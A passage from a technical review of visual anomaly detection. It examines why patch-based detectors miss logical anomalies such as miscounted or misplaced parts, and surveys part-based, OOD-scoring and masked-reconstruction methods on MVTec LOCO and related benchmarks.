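Whatever context DINOv2 adds to its patch features wasn't enough here. The scoring rule probably contributed to the failure. It searches the whole bank for the closest match, and by default the bank includes rotated copies of the reference image, so it contains blue wires in several positions. Any trace of position in the features would then be hard to detect.

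Overall results on MVTec AD hardly reveal this weakness, because only 37 of its 1,258 anomalous test images contain logical anomalies. The rest contain structural ones, such as scratches and dents. A detector that ranked every structural anomaly above every normal image but did no better than chance on the 37 logical ones would still have an AUROC of 98.5% over the pooled images.

### A dataset with rules to break

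MVTec LOCO AD (for "logical constraints"), the successor to MVTec AD, is designed to give both kinds of anomaly equal importance. It has 3,644 images in five categories: 1,772 normal images for training, 304 for validation and 1,568 for testing. The test images contain 89 types of defect. Each category follows fixed rules, and the logical anomalies break them.

| Category | Some of the rules | A logical anomaly | A structural anomaly |
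| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakfast box | Two tangerines and one nectarine on the left, a fixed ratio of cereals to banana chips and almonds on the right | Too many banana chips and almonds | A damaged tangerine |
| Screw bag | Two washers, two nuts, one long screw and one short screw | Two long screws and no short one | A broken screw |
| Pushpins | One pin in each compartment | An empty compartment | A bent pin |
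| Splicing connectors | Two connectors of equal size, joined by one cable whose colour matches their size | A cable of the wrong colour | Damaged insulation |
| Juice bottle | A picture on the label that matches the juice, and a fixed fill level | A cherry label on orange juice | Contamination in the juice |

The orange juice with a cherry label is similar to the cable with two blue wires. Orange juice and cherry labels both occur in the training images, but never on the same bottle. The bag with two long screws is more like the three-eyed face, because a detector has to count to notice the mistake.

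Marking the location of such anomalies raises a problem that scratches don't. If a compartment lacks its pin, a detector might highlight the whole compartment or only a pin-sized spot inside it, and both answers seem right. The dataset's creators therefore give full credit once the highlighted area reaches a saturation threshold:

$$c_i = \min\{1,\ |P \cap A_i| / s_i\}$$

Here $c_i$ is the credit for anomaly $i$, $P$ is the set of highlighted pixels, $A_i$ is the annotated area, and $s_i$ is the threshold. The overall score is the average credit over all anomalies. Suppose a compartment covers 10,000 pixels and a pin covers 1,500. Highlighting 1,500 pixels anywhere in the compartment earns full credit, and highlighting 750 earns half. For a surplus cable, the annotation covers both cables and the threshold is the area of one, because either could be the extra one.

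Student–Teacher, one of several detectors compared on the two kinds of anomaly, has no memory bank but shares PatchCore's local view. A "teacher" network computes features for small squares of the image, and "student" networks learn to predict those features on normal images. Where the students predict badly, the image probably contains something unfamiliar. The largest squares measured 65 × 65 pixels in images of 256 × 256, about 6% of the area. Student–Teacher had the highest AUROC of all the detectors for structural anomalies, but it did markedly worse on logical ones. In simple drawings that should contain exactly one black circle, it easily detected a circle in the wrong colour but missed a second black circle.

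SPADE, another detector that uses features from a pretrained network, did about equally well on both kinds. It first finds the 50 normal images most similar to the new image as a whole, then compares local features only with those. In the creators' examples, it located an extra cable and a banana label on orange juice, but missed a connector installed upside down. These examples are few, but restricting the comparison to similar images plausibly explains the better balance. If the similar images all show normal bottles of orange juice, none of them has a banana label to match the one in the new image.

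Whether a local detector catches an anomaly depends less on whether the anomaly is labelled logical or structural than on how much of the image is needed to notice it. Two pins in one compartment are a logical anomaly, but a local detector found them because a small square can contain both. The same detector missed a stray piece of tangerine in the breakfast box, which is labelled a structural anomaly, because tangerine texture is normal. By this reasoning, a third eye next to another eye should be easier to catch than one on the chin. Larger squares would take in more of the face, but larger regions also vary in more ways, so normal ones would match the stored examples less closely. To detect logical anomalies, later researchers mostly looked for other ways to represent the whole image.

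### Whether recognition networks represent arrangement

A better scoring rule can only help if the network's features encode how parts are arranged. Early evidence was discouraging. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet and VGG-19, two networks trained on ImageNet. One experiment used silhouettes of 40 objects, each filled with the texture of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19 classified 5 of the images by shape and 4 by texture. On average, the correct shape ranked 209th among the network's 1,000 categories, whereas people name these shapes easily.

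In the final experiment, the researchers rearranged the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly, leaving most of the local edges intact. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead kept the overall shape and made the outline jagged, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. They concluded that the networks used local pieces of outline and had no access to global shape.

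Some of the same researchers then tested whether training could teach AlexNet and a newer network, ResNet-50, to recognize relations (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*). One task was to judge whether two outlines had the same shape. When the researchers retrained only AlexNet's last layer, it got 54.4% right, where guessing gives 50%, so its existing features were of little use for the comparison. Retraining every layer helped with the shapes used in training, but performance on new shapes was near chance.

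In another task, closer to counting eyes, the networks had to decide which of two polygons had more sides. They learned to do this for polygons with three to five sides but performed at chance on polygons with six to ten. People learned each relation from relatively few examples and easily applied it to new shapes. The networks had evidently learned something other than the number of sides that worked for the training images. A detector that had learned to expect two eyes in this way might fail on faces that looked different from those in its training images.

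These networks are old, and later models differ a great deal. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 vision models using pairs of pictures made from the same pieces. An image generator produced 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain exactly the same squares, so only the arrangement distinguishes the animals. A patch-memory detector with purely local features and a grid that lines up with the squares would give both pictures the same score, whatever patches were in its memory bank.

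A model earns a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair:

$$\mathrm{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on about 1 pair in 81. The table gives results for four models.

| Model | How it learned | Accuracy on ImageNet | Both pictures right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
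| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | From images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | From category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| BagNet-33 | From category labels, seeing at most 33 × 33 pixels at once | 61.3% | 5.5% |

SigLIP and the ordinary ViT have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP solves more than three times as many pairs. ResNet-50, the newer of the two networks in the polygon experiment, solves 16.7%. All the percentages appear to be fractions of 72 pairs, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large. BagNet-33's features are the closest to the purely local ones in the argument about PatchCore. It recognises most ImageNet photographs from small squares alone, yet it does little better than guessing on the anagrams. Its failure suggests that the other models don't succeed merely by detecting the seams between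 pieces.

To find out where DINOv2 picks up the arrangement of parts, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information. Performance dropped sharply when each patch received information only from patches one or two steps away, especially when the restriction applied to the middle layers. It changed little when patches received information only from those farther away. The ordinary ViT depended less on long-range exchange.

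DINOv2 is therefore sensitive to arrangement, yet AnomalyDINO could not distinguish a swapped cable from a normal one. These results are compatible because AnomalyDINO uses a smaller version of DINOv2 by default and looks up patches one at a time, whereas the anagram test uses the network's classification of the whole picture. Rearranging the squares in the anagram test also changes the object's category, from wolf to elephant, whereas a cable with two blue wires is still a cable and a face with three eyes is still a face.

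Models with high anagram scores may even tend to overlook such errors. Doshi and colleagues compared the features of picture pairs in EVA-CLIP, a model that solves 77.8% of the anagrams. In the early layers, pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar features. By the last layers, two different wolves had more similar features than a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. Features that group pictures by category could easily place a three-eyed face among the other faces. The anagrams don't test this, since every picture in them shows a properly formed object.

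### What a classifier's confidence measures

Many detectors of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, those from a different source than the training data, use a classifier as it is. One common score is the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its favourite category:

$$s_{\text{conf}}(x) = \max_c \, p(y = c \mid x)$$

A low value counts as a sign of an anomaly. Another is the distance between the image's features $e(x)$ and the nearest category average $\mu_c$, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

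$$s_{\text{dist}}(x) = \min_c \, (e(x) - \mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}(e(x) - \mu_c)^\top$$

Detectors built on learned features often treat low classifier confidence or a large feature distance as a sign of an anomaly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures what the user wants to know, which is whether the image comes from outside the training distribution. Low confidence means that the classifier gives no known category a high probability. A large distance means that the image has unusual values on the features the classifier happened to learn.

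A third eye may raise a classifier's confidence that it is seeing a face, which makes the image look more normal to a detector that relies on confidence. Suppose a classifier decides between "face" and "no face" by averaging the evidence from 256 patches. A skin patch contributes 1 point for "face" and an eye patch 5. If each eye covers 6 patches and everything else is skin, a normal face averages 1.19 points and a three-eyed face 1.28. With the usual formula for turning points into probabilities, confidence rises from 76.7% to 78.2%. Real classifiers are more complicated, but in general nothing makes them treat extra evidence as a sign of an anomaly.

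To demonstrate the problem with new classes, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance, because the features that separate cats from vehicles don't separate cats from dogs. They also tested confidence-based scores with 14 models trained on ImageNet. At thresholds that accepted 95% of the normal images, the scores accepted over 60% of the OOD images on average. The reverse error also occurs, because photographs of several objects from known categories lower a classifier's confidence even though they are normal ImageNet images.

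Much of the information a detector misses is present in the features, but a detector trained only on normal images can't identify which features matter. To measure how much the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from both normal and OOD images, although a real detector never has OOD images to train on. On a difficult set of new classes, even the largest DINOv2 model left an error of more than 5% that no score based on its features could remove. The distance score did much worse than the classifier. Restricting it to the most useful combinations of features improved its AUROC by over 10 points on average, but those combinations differed from one kind of OOD image to another. Similarly, a feature that registers a third eye would be one among hundreds, and a detector trained only on normal faces would have no basis for giving it extra weight.

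Adding an "anything else" category and training it on examples doesn't help much either. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters or mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Similarly, a detector trained with three-eyed faces as examples of anomalies might still miss a face with two mouths.

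The same criticism applies to density models, as a one-dimensional example shows. Normal data follow a bell curve centred at 0 and OOD data follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model that fits the normal data perfectly flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 85%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, flags only high values and reaches about 92%. By Bayes' rule, detection depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and even perfect knowledge of $p(x)$ doesn't provide $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$.

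This argument shows only that these scores come with no guarantee, and Li and colleagues accept that they sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. The argument is also stronger for some anomalies than others. In the bell-curve example, the two groups overlap, so the detector has to be designed to look in the right direction. If a three-eyed face has almost no probability among normal faces, a detector with a good enough model of faces could flag it without being designed to look for third eyes. But a classifier can learn to tell faces from trucks without such a model.

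In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville had already attributed good benchmark results to superficial differences between datasets. The usual tests treated a second dataset as anomalous, and low-level statistics are enough to separate pairs such as photographs and house numbers. Even datasets of similar objects differ in how their makers collected and edited the images, so a rising score may only show that detectors have become better at recognising those differences. Ahmed and Courville found that trivial methods did reasonably well on these tests.

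As a remedy, Ahmed and Courville recommended class-split tests within a single dataset, including fine distinctions such as telling one kind of spider from others. This removes many of the accidental differences, but it still tests new classes rather than wrong combinations. They also considered anomalies between known categories, such as a liger for a model trained on lions and tigers, but noted that such images are much harder to collect.

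They also pointed out that what counts as an anomaly depends on the task. A bed in a kitchen is anomalous if the task is to judge scenes, but the kitchen shouldn't matter if the task is to name the object. A network would be worse at this second task if the kitchen made it less certain about the bed. The better it becomes at recognising a bed in any room, the less its confidence is likely to show that this one is in a kitchen.

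## Modelling parts, their number and their relations

A patch-memory detector accepts a third eye because each of its patches resembles a stored one. Most of the best detectors for logical anomalies avoid this problem by dividing the image into parts before comparing it with anything. They can then check the number of parts and their arrangement.

### From a photograph to a list of parts

A segmentation network first labels every pixel with a kind of part, such as eye, mouth or skin, to produce a component map. The detector then reduces the map to a few numbers, such as counts, areas or distances. It learns the usual range of these numbers from normal images and scores a new image by how far its numbers fall outside that range.

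The simplest description of a face is the number of eyes, noses and mouths. A normal face seen from the front has the counts (2, 1, 1) and a three-eyed face has (3, 1, 1). This description leaves out the variation in hair and background that masked the third eye's effect on the likelihood.

Many detectors measure the area of each kind of part instead of counting the parts, because a component map doesn't show where one part ends and a touching part of the same kind begins. If eyes cover 2% of a normal portrait on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, a third eye of the usual size raises the share to 3%, which is four standard deviations above the mean. In the earlier example, the same eye changed the likelihood by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. But area is an imperfect substitute for a count, because a third eye of half the usual width and height adds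 only one standard deviation, and a surprised expression might add as much.

*EviRef* (Huang, Cai et al., 2026) combines the areas of several kinds of part using the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for normal variation in the same way as the feature distance for OOD images. For a single part, this is the number of standard deviations between its area and the mean. The distance also allows for correlations between parts. For example, eyes and mouth both look bigger when the camera is closer, so large eyes are less suspicious if the mouth is large too.

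Areas and counts don't change if an eye and the mouth trade places, so the detector also needs positions. For each pair of part types $a$ and $b$, EviRef records

$$r_{ab} = \left(x_a - x_b,\ y_a - y_b,\ \lVert c_a - c_b \rVert,\ \frac{A_a}{A_b}\right)$$

where $c_a = (x_a, y_a)$ is the centre of region $a$ and $A_a$ is its area. The third entry is the straight-line distance between the two centres. Suppose both eyes are 40% of the way down the image and the mouth is 75% of the way down. The centre of the eye region is then 35 points above the mouth. After one eye and the mouth trade places, it is 17.5 points below the mouth, far outside any normal range.

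This description can still miss misplaced parts. If one eye moves up by 8 points and the other down by 8, the centre of the eye region stays where it was. EviRef also measures areas within each quarter of the image, but both eyes are still in their usual quarters. The face would look badly wrong, yet these numbers would hardly change. EviRef's third score, based on features of the whole image, might register the difference.

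The number of visible parts also changes for legitimate reasons. Suppose 90% of normal photographs show two eyes, 7% show one because the face is in profile, and 3% show none because of sunglasses. From the count alone, a face seen from the front with one eye missing has a surprisal of only 3.8 bits. A three-eyed person in profile might show two eyes, which is the most common count. The detector should therefore use the surprisal of the count *given* the pose and whatever covers the face, just as wings are surprising only given that the object is a car. It would then find two eyes suspicious in profile, as well as one eye on an uncovered face seen from the front.

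Factory cameras mostly remove the need to allow for pose, but products can come in several versions. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) point out that a classifier that treats all juice bottles as one class may learn that each label and each juice is normal by itself, and miss a bottle whose label doesn't match its juice. They therefore group the normal images automatically and give each group its own class. For faces, similar grouping might separate profiles from frontal views.

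### What the main designs store

CSAD, a detector from 2024, divides the component map into patches and stores histograms of the labels in them. It then compares the histograms of a new image with the stored ones. Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj (2025) argue in *SALAD* that such hand-designed summaries discard too much information about where parts are and how they relate. Their detector, also called SALAD, learns directly from the maps.

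SALAD creates its component maps without hand-made labels. It sorts image features into six clusters, uses a general segmentation model to find precise outlines, and labels each outline with the cluster that covers most of it. A smaller network then learns to produce these maps directly from photographs.

SALAD learns which maps are normal by damaging normal ones. It erases a part, inserts one from another image, or pastes in an irregular patch with a random label. One network learns to restore the original map, and a second learns to mark what changed. If they were trained on faces, the first network would learn to replace an extra eye on a cheek with skin, and the second would learn to mark the eye. SALAD adds this result to the scores of two other branches, one for local defects and one that compares the average features of each kind of part with their normal values.

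The same researchers designed ObjectCore for cases with only a few normal images (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, in *ObjectCore*). It stores a separate list of features for every object it finds. For a new image, it retrieves the most similar normal image and pairs up the objects in the two images at the lowest total cost. The cost of pairing object $t$ with object $s$ is

$$d(t, s) = d_{\cos}(o_t, o_s) + 0.1\,|m_t - m_s|$$

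where $o$ is an object's average features, $d_{\cos}$ measures how much two lists of features differ, and $m$ is the object's size. Objects without a partner get a high score. If a three-eyed face is compared with a normal one, one eye has no partner. Choosing the most similar image also allows for pose to some extent, because a profile would probably be compared with another profile. But the cost doesn't include position, so an eye and a mouth that trade places can each find a nearly perfect partner. Fučka and colleagues do show examples where ObjectCore detects a wrong arrangement. It may do so because the features contain some information about an object's surroundings.

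*LogiCo* (Zhang, Xu and Zhou, 2026) identifies parts by name. It labels each small patch of the image with the best match from a list of words such as "peach" and "orange", then replaces the patch's features with the average for that kind of part. This removes texture but keeps the layout. During training, LogiCo deletes, swaps, duplicates or partly erases parts, and a network learns to restore the original detailed features. At test time, the anomaly score is high where the restored features differ from the real ones. A second network reconstructs fine detail to find structural anomalies, and a third checks the component map for wrong quantities.

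The detector in *Hypergraph Normal World Models for Logical Visual Anomaly Detection* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed groups of image patches, such as a quarter of the image, a row or the centre, instead of segmenting the image into parts. Each group is a link in a hypergraph, a network whose links can connect more than two points. The detector stores the normal average features of each group and how similar pairs of groups normally are.

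The table gives each detector's AUROC on MVTec LOCO as its designers reported it, except for CSAD, whose figures come from Fučka and colleagues.

| Detector | What it stores or learns | What raises the score | Logical | Structural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSAD | Histograms of part labels | Unusual amounts of a part | 96.7% | 94.0% |
| SALAD | How to restore damaged component maps | Differences from the restored map | 96.5% | 95.7% |
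| LogiCo | How to restore features from a simplified layout | Differences from the restored features, wrong quantities | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| ObjectCore, four normal images | Features and size of each object | Objects without a good partner | 80.8% for both kinds together | |
| Hypergraph model, breakfast box only | Normal features of regions and their similarities | Unusual regions or similarities | 92.8% | 72.1% |

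Only the first three rows are comparable. ObjectCore had four normal images per category, whereas the others had about 350. With the same four images, SALAD reached only 71.4%. The hypergraph result covers just one of the five categories.

### How much the parts contribute

The screw bag is the clearest case for modelling parts, because the screws, nuts and washers are arranged differently in every image. EfficientAD, which compares local features and a reconstruction of the whole image, reaches 93.5% on logical anomalies for pushpins but only 58.1% for screw bags. On screw bags, Fučka and colleagues report 93.9% for SALAD and 99.9% for CSAD.

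Even a detector that models parts seems to need a separate way to count them. On the breakfast box, LogiCo without its third network, which examines the component map, reached 98.6% on misplaced parts and 99.3% on missing ones, but only 90.1% on wrong counts. Adding that network raised the figure for wrong counts to 99.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that quantities are hard to learn from features and easier to learn from maps. However, the network also made LogiCo less accurate at locating anomalies, because it often identifies the right kind of part without showing which copy is the extra one. For a three-eyed face, it would often be enough to know that there are too many eyes.

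The advantage of modelling parts is harder to measure than the table suggests. When Zhang and colleagues ran the published code of earlier detectors, SALAD reached 91.7% on logical anomalies instead of 96.5%, and CSAD 92.6% instead of 96.7%. On pushpins, SALAD fell from 100% to 86.1%. However, Efe and Temizel measured 96.4% for SALAD and 97.7% for CSAD on unaltered images. It is unclear why these results disagree, but the disagreement is larger than any difference among the three leading detectors in the table, so their ranking means little.

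The difference between SALAD's published and rerun results also matters when comparing it with detectors that don't model parts. *UniSLAD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines patch memories with pooled features of the whole image and reaches 93.1% on MVTec LOCO overall. SALAD's published overall figure is three points higher, at 96.1%, but its rerun figure is 93.2%. Pooled features can reflect some wrong quantities without segmentation, because an extra part changes the average, but they capture much less about where the part is.

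The hypergraph results also suggest caution about how much relations between regions add. On the breakfast box, the hypergraph model reached 92.8% on logical anomalies, against 84.3% for a patch memory with the same kind of features. Using only the average features of each region gave 90.6%, while using only the similarities between regions gave 86.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from knowing what each region normally contains. The hypergraph model did much worse than the patch memory on structural anomalies (72.1% against 86.5%).

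Nie and colleagues tested sensitivity to arrangement by shuffling blocks of features from normal images. The anomaly score rose for every image, from an average of 0.7 to 83.8, whereas slight noise in the features added only 0.2. The score therefore depends on arrangement, unlike that of a simple patch memory. But shuffling disrupts the whole layout, so the result is weak evidence about whether the score would detect one misplaced eye in a face.

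### When the list of parts is wrong or incomplete

If the segmentation is wrong, the anomaly detector compares the wrong numbers. The object detector that ObjectCore builds on was off by an average of 5.6 objects per image until Fučka and colleagues retrained it on its own imperfect detections, which reduced the error to 0.8. Without this retraining, ObjectCore's AUROC on MVTec LOCO was 11.8 points lower, because missed objects made normal images look incomplete. The remaining error is still a concern for anomalies that involve only one object, such as an extra eye.

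Small parts are a particular problem. LogiCo works with patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removes very small regions from its maps, since these are usually mistakes. In a group photograph, an eye may be smaller than one patch, so LogiCo could remove the third eye too. A segmentation network trained only on normal images, where eyes never occur on cheeks, may also learn to label everything on a cheek as skin. CSAD partly guards against this by pasting extra parts into its segmentation network's training images.

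Some detectors tolerate segmentation errors better than others. LogiCo reaches 98.9% on juice bottles even though its segmentation has trouble telling the three kinds of juice apart. Its reconstruction network can restore normal features even where the map has the wrong label, so a mislabelled normal bottle doesn't necessarily raise a false alarm. Better maps still help, though. SALAD's logical AUROC rises from 96.5% to 98.7% when its maps come from a network trained on hand-labelled examples.

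A detector also needs a word or cluster for each part, which is a problem when the anomaly is something new. If a button of the same size replaces an eye, a detector that has labels only for eyes, noses, mouths, skin and hair may label the button "eye" as the closest match, and the counts, areas and positions will all be normal. Huang and colleagues describe the same problem with unfamiliar objects in their scenes, so they added the whole-image score, which doesn't depend on the component map.

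Other rules concern properties that the description doesn't include. In one scene, the colour of a rope must match the colour word printed on its label. EviRef checks this with a text reader and a purpose-built comparison. Its average over ten scenes is 88.9% with visual evidence alone and 92.1% with the text reader. If the reader affects only the rope scene, as seems to be the case, it adds about 32 points there, so the score from visual evidence alone can't be above about 68%. Knowing the parts and their positions was of limited use for this rule until someone added a way to read the label.

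Even with a complete description, normal examples don't determine the rules. If a variation occurs in a tenth of normal products, the chance that four randomly chosen examples all lack it is $0.9^4$, or 66%. With 50 examples, the chance falls to 0.5%, but a variation that occurs in 1% of products would still be missing 61% of the time. A detector can't tell from the examples whether a missing variation, such as an eyepatch in a small collection of portraits, is forbidden or merely rare.

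Damaging normal images during training doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the damage produces anomalies. Erasing the glasses from a face's component map leaves a normal face, but a method like SALAD's would label it an anomaly. Zhang and colleagues recommend LogiCo's quantity network for products that have fixed quantities, so a person has to know whether quantity matters, as it does for eyes but not for freckles.

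### Darker images and busier backgrounds

Detectors that use component maps can lose much of their accuracy when test images vary in brightness and zoom, even though the maps record what a part is and not how bright it looks. Efe and Temizel randomly assigned each MVTec LOCO test image to one of seven conditions: unaltered, darkened to one of three degrees, or zoomed out to one of three degrees. None of these changes breaks a rule about the product, but CSAD's AUROC on logical anomalies fell from 97.7% to 68.1%, and SALAD's from 96.4% to 62.3%. Every detector they tested that compares images with normal data lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points.

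Many altered normal images scored higher than the median unaltered anomaly. Zooming out can have this effect. In the portrait example, shrinking the face to 80% of its width and height reduces the share of the image covered by eyes from 2% to 1.28%. This is 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, so a normal face looks almost as unusual as the three-eyed one. Measuring the eyes relative to the face would fix this error, but not the mistakes that a segmentation network makes in dim light.

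Efe and Temizel train a classifier to separate normal images from edited versions that break a rule, such as a pushpin compartment with two pins, rather than comparing each new image with normal data. A language model proposes up to 20 kinds of violation from a written description of the product, an image editor creates them, and people check the results. Each edited image has largely the same lighting and camera position as its original, so these features do little to help the classifier tell the two apart. The classifier reaches 94.9% on unaltered images and 94.1% on the mixture. When trained without darkened or zoomed-out images, it still reaches 93.2% and 92.5%.

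This is strong evidence that the earlier detectors' losses are avoidable, at least for these two changes. But the changes are artificial, and Efe and Temizel make no claim about real ones. Their classifier might also miss a violation that resembles none of its training examples.

VID-AD, a newer dataset, tests a different kind of robustness. It contains ten scenes, each under five conditions: a white, cable or mesh background, low light, and blur. The table gives some of the average AUROCs from Huang and colleagues.

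| Detector | White background | Cables | Mesh | Low light | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchCore | 49.5% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 49.0% | 52.8% |
| EfficientAD | 57.1% | 51.5% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| CSAD | 87.8% | 76.1% | 83.5% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| EviRef | 93.0% | 91.6% | 91.8% | 92.3% | 91.7% |

PatchCore is at chance level under all conditions, which fits the argument that a patch memory has no information about wrong combinations. CSAD does far better but loses almost 12 points when cables replace the white background. EviRef is hardly affected. It defines the parts once, from images with a white background, and uses those definitions under all conditions. It also keeps separate scores for the quantities of parts, their relations and the content of the whole image.

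However, EviRef's stable results don't show that it would pass Efe and Temizel's test. In VID-AD, each detector gets 50 normal images taken under the same condition as the test images, so it can learn what is normal in low light, for example, before being tested in it. Efe and Temizel instead changed the conditions after training and mixed them in one test, which is closer to what happens when a factory lamp fails overnight.

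### From factory scenes to other photographs

MVTec LOCO has only five kinds of scene, and researchers have spent years choosing designs by their results on it. VID-AD gives an idea of how well those results transfer. With the white background, CSAD reaches 87.8%, compared with 96.7% on logical anomalies in MVTec LOCO, and EfficientAD falls from 86.8% to 57.1%. VID-AD's smaller number of normal images may explain part of the difference, and its anomalies may also be harder. But both datasets show orderly scenes with fixed rules, and open-ended photographs differ from them much more than they differ from each other.

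These methods would probably work on portraits, because portraits have few parts in a nearly constant layout and a developer can collect thousands of normal examples. Parts could be segmented by name, as in LogiCo, with "eye" and "mouth" in place of "peach" and "orange". A detector that counted eyes and allowed for pose would then have a good chance of catching a third eye. None of these groups tested faces, so this is an extrapolation from how the methods work.

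When photographs can show anything, the approach does not have enough normal examples to learn from. With six kinds of part, a detector has to learn the relations between 15 pairs, and 350 images may be plenty. With 1,000 kinds of object, there are 499,500 pairs, and most of them rarely or never occur together in the training images. EviRef ignores any pair that appears in fewer than 10% of normal images, which is sensible for a breakfast tray but would exclude nearly every pair in a general collection. It would have no record of how hydrants and mailboxes are normally arranged, and therefore no basis for flagging a hydrant on top of a mailbox.

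Treating every unseen pair as an anomaly would be worse, because ordinary photographs constantly contain new combinations. A cello next to a bicycle may never have occurred in the training data, but it isn't anomalous. To distinguish it from the hydrant on the mailbox, a detector needs knowledge that applies to objects it has never seen together, for example that heavy street fixtures stand on the ground. Component histograms and stored distances don't contain such knowledge, no matter how many factory scenes they come from.

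## Predicting each part from the rest of the image

A detector can detect out-of-place parts without a list of parts by hiding a piece of the photograph, predicting it from its surroundings, and comparing the prediction with the original. This tests whether a part is expected where it appears, rather than whether it is common. An eye on a forehead is unexpected, even though eyes are common in photographs of faces.

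### Common overall, unexpected here

One score compares how probable a part is overall with how probable it is in its context, meaning its position and the rest of the image:

$$s(\text{part}) = \log_2 p(\text{part}) - \log_2 p(\text{part} \mid \text{context})$$

The negative of this score is the pointwise mutual information between the part and its context, a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance.

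Suppose that an eye appears in 1 in 50 patches overall, in 90% of patches where an eye belongs, and in only 1 in 1,000,000 patches on a forehead. A scar appears in 1 in 10,000 patches, whether on the forehead or elsewhere.

| Patch | Surprisal overall | Surprisal in context | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye on a forehead | 5.6 bits | 19.9 bits | 14.3 bits |
| Scar on a forehead | 13.3 bits | 13.3 bits | 0 bits |
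| Eye in its usual place | 5.6 bits | 0.2 bits | −5.5 bits |

The scar has higher overall surprisal than the misplaced eye, and both have high surprisal in context. Only the difference, surprisal in context minus overall surprisal, distinguishes the misplaced part from the merely rare one. This score also detects missing parts. If half of all patches show skin, but only 1 in 1,000 does where an eye belongs, skin in that place scores 9 bits. A scratch that is equally likely anywhere scores 0, so a detector needs a second score for structural anomalies such as scratches.

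Fourteen bits may seem too few, since a penalty of 30 bits disappeared in the likelihood of the whole image. But this score judges each patch separately, and normal patches rarely score high. If the probabilities are correct, the average of $p(\text{part})/p(\text{part} \mid \text{context})$ over normal patches is at most 1. It follows that

$$P(s \ge t) \le 2^{-t}$$

for a normal patch. At most one normal patch in 20,000 therefore reaches 14.3 bits. With 1,024 patches per image, a threshold at that level flags at most about 5% of normal faces and still catches the eye on the forehead.

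*Out of Context* (2026) argues for this approach in general. The same observation can be normal under some operating conditions and anomalous under others, so a detector should infer the conditions and judge the observation relative to them. The conditional probability is hard to estimate because hardly any context occurs twice.

### How an autoencoder copies the third eye

An autoencoder seems like a simple way to learn what normal faces look like. Its encoder network compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. Both learn from normal faces, and the reconstruction error is the anomaly score. If the autoencoder could rebuild only normal faces, it would replace a third eye with skin, and the error there would be large.

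However, Bhattad and colleagues point out that training an autoencoder on faces rewards accurate copies of faces but doesn't penalise accurate copies of anything else. A compression method that works for many kinds of image therefore meets the training objective as well as one that works only for faces. They call this "peeking", because the autoencoder passes on some of the image it is being used to check.

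Suppose an autoencoder's code is just a thumbnail of the image. Shrinking a colour image from 128 × 128 pixels to 16 × 16 compresses it 64-fold, from 49,152 values to 768. A third eye would survive as well as the other two, and all three would look equally blurred after enlargement, so the error at the third eye would be no larger than at a normal one. Real autoencoders learn more efficient codes, but nothing in their training rules out this kind of copying. In the extreme case, the network returns every input unchanged, which *Revisiting Deep Feature Reconstruction for Logical and Structural Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2024) describes as a collapse to an identity mapping.

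A shorter code lets an autoencoder copy less of its input but makes its reconstructions worse. In the simple drawings that should contain one black circle, a variational autoencoder detected the second circle that Student–Teacher had missed. It also raised many false alarms on a normal drawing, because it couldn't reconstruct that drawing accurately either.

### Hiding the region first

Bhattad and colleagues prevented peeking by blanking out a box in the image before the encoder receives it. The error inside box $b$ is

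$$r_b(x) = \left|\, x_b - D(E(x_{\setminus b}))_b \,\right|$$

where $x_{\setminus b}$ is the image without the box, $E$ the encoder and $D$ the decoder. During training, the boxes are in random places, so the network has to learn to fill in any part of a face from the rest. At test time, the boxes measure 32 × 32 pixels and form a regular grid, and the largest error is the score. If a box covers an eye on a cheek, the network has only the surrounding skin to go by and will probably predict more skin.

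They first tested whether the method could detect eyeglasses after training only on faces without them. Scoring the prediction errors by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 92.5%, and using the largest error alone gave 81.5%. Features from a face-recognition network gave only 52.8%, although a classifier trained on labelled examples could identify glasses from those same features with 99.4% accuracy. Predicting hidden regions largely removed the need to know which features matter, because the errors were concentrated where the glasses were. The scoring rule still mattered, since a one-class support vector machine reached only 53.8% with the same errors.

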